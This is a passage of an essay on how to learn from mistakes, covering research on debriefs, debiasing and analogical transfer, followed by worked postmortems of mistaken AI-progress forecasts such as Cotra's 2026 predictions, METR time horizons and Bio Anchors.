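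Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* reports that training led forecasters to revise their estimates more often and in smaller steps, though nobody had explicitly told them to make smaller revisions. This supports the first of Galef's three habits better than the third. Kokotajlo also looked for the data behind Tetlock's claim about "perpetual beta" but found neither data nor a definition precise enough to measure, so the claim adds little to the case for reviewing mistakes.

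### Debriefs after a performance

Armies, hospitals and airlines have long held debriefs, in which people discuss what they just did and how to do it better. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* and found an average benefit of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. Individuals gained about as much as teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call the benefit a 25% improvement, but this seems to mean that an average performer would rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group. The benefit was smaller on objective measures (0.58) than on subjective ratings (1.07). Many of the studies didn't assign people at random.

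A 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies put the average at 0.79. It found that debriefs worked better when participants could review an objective record of their performance, such as a recording. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no difference between debriefs with and without such aids, although only six of their samples clearly lacked them.

These are large effects for sessions that lasted 18 minutes on average. But Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded solitary reflection and diaries, because their definition of a debrief required at least one source of information besides the person's own account, such as a teammate, an observer or a video. Among the debriefs they counted, the benefit was only 0.25 when nobody led the discussion, and that figure comes from just two samples. Most of the studies also used simulations and measured the kind of performance that people had just discussed. Tannenbaum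 and Cerasoli left it to future research to test whether someone could use the lessons with a different team.

Studies of debriefs are good evidence that people can correct mistakes within a domain with help from others. A surgeon who reviews a recording with a colleague can expect to do the next operation better. The studies don't establish that the review will also improve her predictions in unrelated areas, such as the sale of her house.

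### Using a lesson on a different task

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether people would use a lesson without being reminded of it. Graduate business students played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. After each episode, they learned how much bias they had shown in each decision and how they might have avoided it, then did practice problems. In a separate course, without being told of any connection to the game, the students decided whether a racing team should compete despite the risk of engine failure. They could see that failure was almost certain in cold weather only if they compared two charts in the case instead of stopping at the first.

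Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, which was the wrong answer, compared with 58.8% of those who had already played the game. That is a relative drop of 19%, the figure now in the journal's abstract, though earlier copies have 29%. The benefit was not significantly smaller for students who had trained more than six weeks earlier.

The students had chosen their own training dates, so more capable ones may have signed up earlier. Those who trained first scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and her colleagues adjusted for this difference, and also compared students who had played the game in the day or two before the case with those who played in the day or two after. The benefit remained. Still, most trained students got the case wrong. They had also learned from the game which errors they were making, whereas someone reviewing her own mistake has to identify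 the error herself.

Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, studied what makes a lesson carry over by using cases to teach novices to negotiate. In one of their three experiments, people who compared two cases were markedly better at applying the strategy from the cases to a new problem than people who studied the same cases separately. In another, the more help people had with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a live negotiation. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found that analysing the cases separately was no better than no training.

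Reviewing mistakes one at a time, however carefully, may not produce this kind of transfer. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote it, and describe the research on explaining a single example to oneself as inconsistent. A person who wants a domain-general lesson should therefore compare a new mistake with an old one from a different subject. The man who misremembered when a restaurant was open might compare that mistake with the time he gave a friend an outdated train fare. In both cases, he was sure of a fact without asking when he had learned it.

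Finding a shared principle was easier in the experiments than it is in life, because the researchers chose cases that had one. Two of a person's own mistakes may have nothing in common, and someone determined to find a common cause will probably find one anyway. Comparing mistakes can suggest a lesson, but the person still has to check it against judgments that turned out well.

### When people know the lesson and don't use it

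*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports that early attempts to reduce biases through training, long before the detective game, had little success. Sellier and her colleagues write that trainees improved on the kinds of problem they had practised but often failed on new ones, unless their training was as extensive as a statistics course or they knew they were being tested. Galef's workshops led her to a similar view, and she wrote that knowing how to reason "wasn't the cure-all I thought it was."

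Daniel Kahneman, for example, made a mistake he had studied himself. In 1971 he and Amos Tversky published a paper on researchers' misplaced faith in small samples. Forty years later, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he told readers that "disbelief is not an option" about social priming, the idea that subtle cues can change people's behaviour. Many of those findings rested on small studies, and critics later showed how weak the evidence was. In a reply quoted in Elassad's *10 Times Scientists Admitted They Were Wrong*, Kahneman said he had known that the samples were small and the effects perhaps implausibly large, but was impressed that so many laboratories agreed. "I knew all I needed to know to moderate my enthusiasm," he wrote, but he hadn't thought it through.

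The agreement among the studies should have worried Kahneman. If each of ten small studies has an even chance of detecting a real effect, all ten will succeed only about once in a thousand times, so a long run of successes suggests that some failures went unpublished. Kahneman knew the general lesson about small samples, but the coherence of a whole literature reassured him. A rule with a trigger might have helped: "When I'm impressed that many small studies agree, I'll ask how many should have failed."

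This is one case, and people remember it because it is ironic. Nobody has a list of the weak studies Kahneman rejected because of what he knew about samples. But the case does show that decades of expertise don't guarantee that a lesson will come to mind.

A sceptic on LessWrong argued that a general method, such as breaking a skill into smaller skills, can be useful in many fields but contribute little in each. The sceptic's intuition was that perhaps 95% of what a person needs is knowledge of the particular field, so refining the general method soon brings diminishing returns. The tournament results are evidence against the strongest version of this view, since an hour of general training improved forecasts on very varied questions. But they fit a weaker version, in which a few simple principles help modestly and further refinement adds little.

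### Reviewing mistakes alone

None of these studies tested Galef's practice, in which one person diagnoses her own mistake and uses the lesson on an unrelated subject. The negotiation experiments come closest in one respect, because Loewenstein and his colleagues found that people negotiating alone used the strategy about as well as teams did. A person can also practise calibration alone. The Good Judgment Project's researchers cite several earlier studies in which feedback improved calibration, and *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post by a staff member at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes learning it mainly from a computer game.

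Working out the cause of an error is harder alone. The debriefs had observers and recordings, and the detective game had experts who had already identified the biases. A person without these can get some of the same benefit from dated notes, old emails, or a colleague who reads her reasoning before hearing her explanation of what went wrong.

She will also struggle to tell whether her reviews are working. Suppose a new rule reduces her misses from 30% to 20%, which would be an excellent result. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 290 scored predictions from before she adopted the rule and 290 from after. Few people make that many, and by the time they did, much else about their lives and their predictions would have changed.

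Brookshire can learn something sooner by tracking only the occasions when the rule applies. She could note each time she was about to announce a pattern, whether she remembered to look at her last 20 cases, and whether they changed what she wrote. If she usually forgot, she would need a better trigger. If she remembered every time for a year and the cases never changed what she wrote, she could reasonably drop the rule.

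## How to learn from mistaken predictions about AI

Few people will score hundreds of their own predictions, but anyone can study other people's. AI forecasters have published many dated, numerical predictions, and many of the outcomes are now known. A forecaster whose number was too low can raise her other AI forecasts, which is a domain-specific correction, or look for a lesson about how she forecasts in any domain.

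### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at the testing nonprofit METR, published her predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One concerned METR's 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

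By March she thought this was much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reported that METR had estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and ten months of the year remained. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also changed her method, deciding that she would have done better to use only the previous year's data than a rule of thumb drawn from seven years of data.

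*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. By then, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). If a working week means 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low, but her March forecast looks too high, because at that rate 40 hours in late November becomes only about 52 by the end of December.

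The length of METR's time horizons is less certain than their rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Raising Cotra's other January forecasts would not have improved all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 37 benchmarks into one score. When Cotra forecast a top score of 169, the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, took the lead with 166. Cotra made both forecasts on the same day about the same technology. The one that matched recent growth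 has held up much better than the one she based on a seven-year average.

Cotra also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $110 billion in December. Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra described $110 billion as about a fivefold increase on the $30.5 billion of December 2025, but it is only 3.6 times as much, and a fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. Part of the miss was therefore a multiplication error, and the lesson to check the multiplication applies to any subject.

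In August, again on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used two AI models to help her score ten qualitative forecasts. She had given AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

| Subject | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not done |
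| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A much longer or better game | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

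A calibrated forecaster would expect four successes in the easier group and one in the harder group by December, so the counts alone are not evidence of an error. Cotra judged the timing, and thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not automatically raise her 10% estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

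### Several misses with one cause

A larger record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022 to predict threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

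| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. A superforecaster who concluded from AI that technology moves faster than he thinks would have repeated the experts'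 mistake on hydrogen. He would have done better to extend the current trend, because individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that did only that. The algorithm had some advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

The four AI results also look like stronger evidence than they are. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models would improve. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of very rapid improvement, and expects all four results if it happens and none if it doesn't. She therefore gives each result a 10% chance. If all four happen, she has been surprised only once, by something she thought was 10% likely. She should reconsider how likely rapid improvement was, but she has no reason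 to distrust all her other 10% predictions.

Different forecasters' mistakes can also share a cause. When Todd scored his own predictions in October, he had two clear misses, both of which predicted much slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's time horizon forecast went wrong for much the same reason. Treating these three misses as separate evidence that AI forecasts are too low means counting one cause three times. A forecaster who switches to the faster trend, then raises all her forecasts because there were so many misses, corrects for the same mistake twice.

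AI's progress in mathematics is a better reason to raise forecasts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That belief about AI was mistaken, and the right correction is specific to AI.

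### Two diagnoses of older mistakes

In 2020 Cotra wrote a report known as Bio Anchors. It estimated how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), using comparisons such as the human brain, and when AI companies would have that much. Its central date was in the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late to Scott Alexander. The date is hard to score because people disagree about what would count as AGI, but Alexander could check the inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

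Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she underestimated the growth of effective computation, which was 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would reduce the 22 years to about 13.

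Cotra said in her report that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lowered this gain of about 68% a year because she expected slower progress on tasks without a clear benchmark. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whose critique Alexander quotes, complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. A couple planning a new kitchen make the same mistake if they spend a weekend comparing taps and then guess the builder's bill. The lesson is to find the input that changes the answer most and work on it first.

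A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure might have influenced which assumptions Cotra chose, since reasonable versions of the model could have produced earlier dates. The commenter admitted that such influence was impossible to demonstrate. Alexander's explanation has better support, because Cotra's notes show where she spent her time.

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, found people preoccupied with AI, and wrote an article worrying that it would distract them from helping the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he traces his mistake about AI to two habits. He assumed that mainstream institutions would already be responding if the danger were real, and he dismissed anything that sounded like futurism. He now also gives much more credence to the people who were worried about AI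 then, which he calls "a blunt heuristic".

Trusting that community more is a domain-specific correction about whom to believe on AI. The two habits could mislead him on any subject, but they are harder to test than Cotra's growth rate. Matthews picked a group that turned out to be right. He would need a list of small groups that predicted upheaval, including those that were wrong, to judge how reliable the calm of large institutions is as a guide. He mentions one such group, the Extropians, some of whose speculation went badly wrong. A more modest lesson would be to ask, before taking comfort from an institution's silence, whether anyone there has tried to forecast the question.

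### Forecasts that failed differently

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2040, which places many of them roughly in the community that Matthews now trusts.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
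| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Someone who looked only at Cybench might overfit by adding 20 points to every benchmark forecast. That would have corrected the Cybench forecast, but it would have made the FrontierMath forecast worse and pushed the SWE-bench forecast above 100%. Even with SWE-bench capped at 100%, the average error on the four benchmarks would have risen from 10.1 points to 11.5. Forecasters' explanations of their Cybench answers suggest narrower lessons. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high hacking scores.

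A domain-specific correction can be very useful. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes one. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. Easy checking helps because companies can train models on such tasks and the models can then keep testing and fixing their own work. This explanation gives no reason to raise forecasts for work that is hard to check. In METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations, and staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

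Some well-known forecasts of AI progress were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic, according to Todd, was earning around $65 billion. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reported that coding agents had recently improved faster than the scenario's authors expected. A rule of always expecting faster progress would have improved their forecasts of coding and revenue but made the scenario as a whole less accurate.

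Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like also overestimated some developments and underestimated others. He told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he had overestimated AI propaganda and how fast chip factories would be built. He had also predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users when there were billions. Collier wondered whether people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo called that a myth and said that chip factories were only one case. He drew a smaller lesson from having wrongly imagined that AI assistants would play video games with their users. He thought he should have roughly calculated whether a company could make money from it.

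### A postmortem of the 24-hour forecast

Cotra published her reasoning as well as her forecast, so it is possible to take her 24 hours through all six steps of a review. Much of the diagnosis is her own. Starting from five hours, the trends she could have used in January implied these horizons for the end of 2026:

| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Counting from 1 January | Counting from 24 November |
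|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

1. Old belief: the longest horizon that METR reports by 31 December 2026 will be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it falls between 15 and 40.
2. What she knew: Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Her rule of thumb, two doublings a year, gave 20 hours. She also knew that growth might have sped up since 2024, but didn't calculate what the faster trend implied.
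3. The step that failed: she raised 20 hours to 24 to allow for faster growth. Measured in doublings, that is only a quarter of the way to 43, though she says she took the faster trend seriously. She also counted from January, when Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November.
4. Possible lessons, from narrow to broad: raise AI forecasts; use the past year's growth to forecast the next year; before adjusting for a possible change in trend, calculate what each trend implies.
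5. Test: raising AI forecasts would have hurt on SWE-bench and the capabilities index, and her own jump to 100 hours was probably too large. Using the past year's growth works for the index, but would fail after a year with an unusual, one-off jump. Calculating both trends takes a minute and does no harm in any of these cases.
6. Rule: "When I'm about to adjust a forecast because a trend may have changed, I'll first work out the number each trend gives and check the date of my starting figure."

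Another mistake also supports checking the date, and it is the same one the man at the locked restaurant made. The survey on 2025 gave forecasters a starting figure for AI revenue that relied on OpenAI's numbers from August 2024, although the question was about December to December.

A tenant could use the same rule. Suppose her rent is £1,000 a month, after rising 3% a year for a decade and then 12% last year. Next year's rent would be £1,030 on the old trend and £1,120 on the new one. If she thinks the two trends are equally likely to continue, she should budget for about £1,075. A small adjustment like Cotra's would have given her about £1,050. If last year's rise paid for a new boiler, she should stay closer to £1,030.
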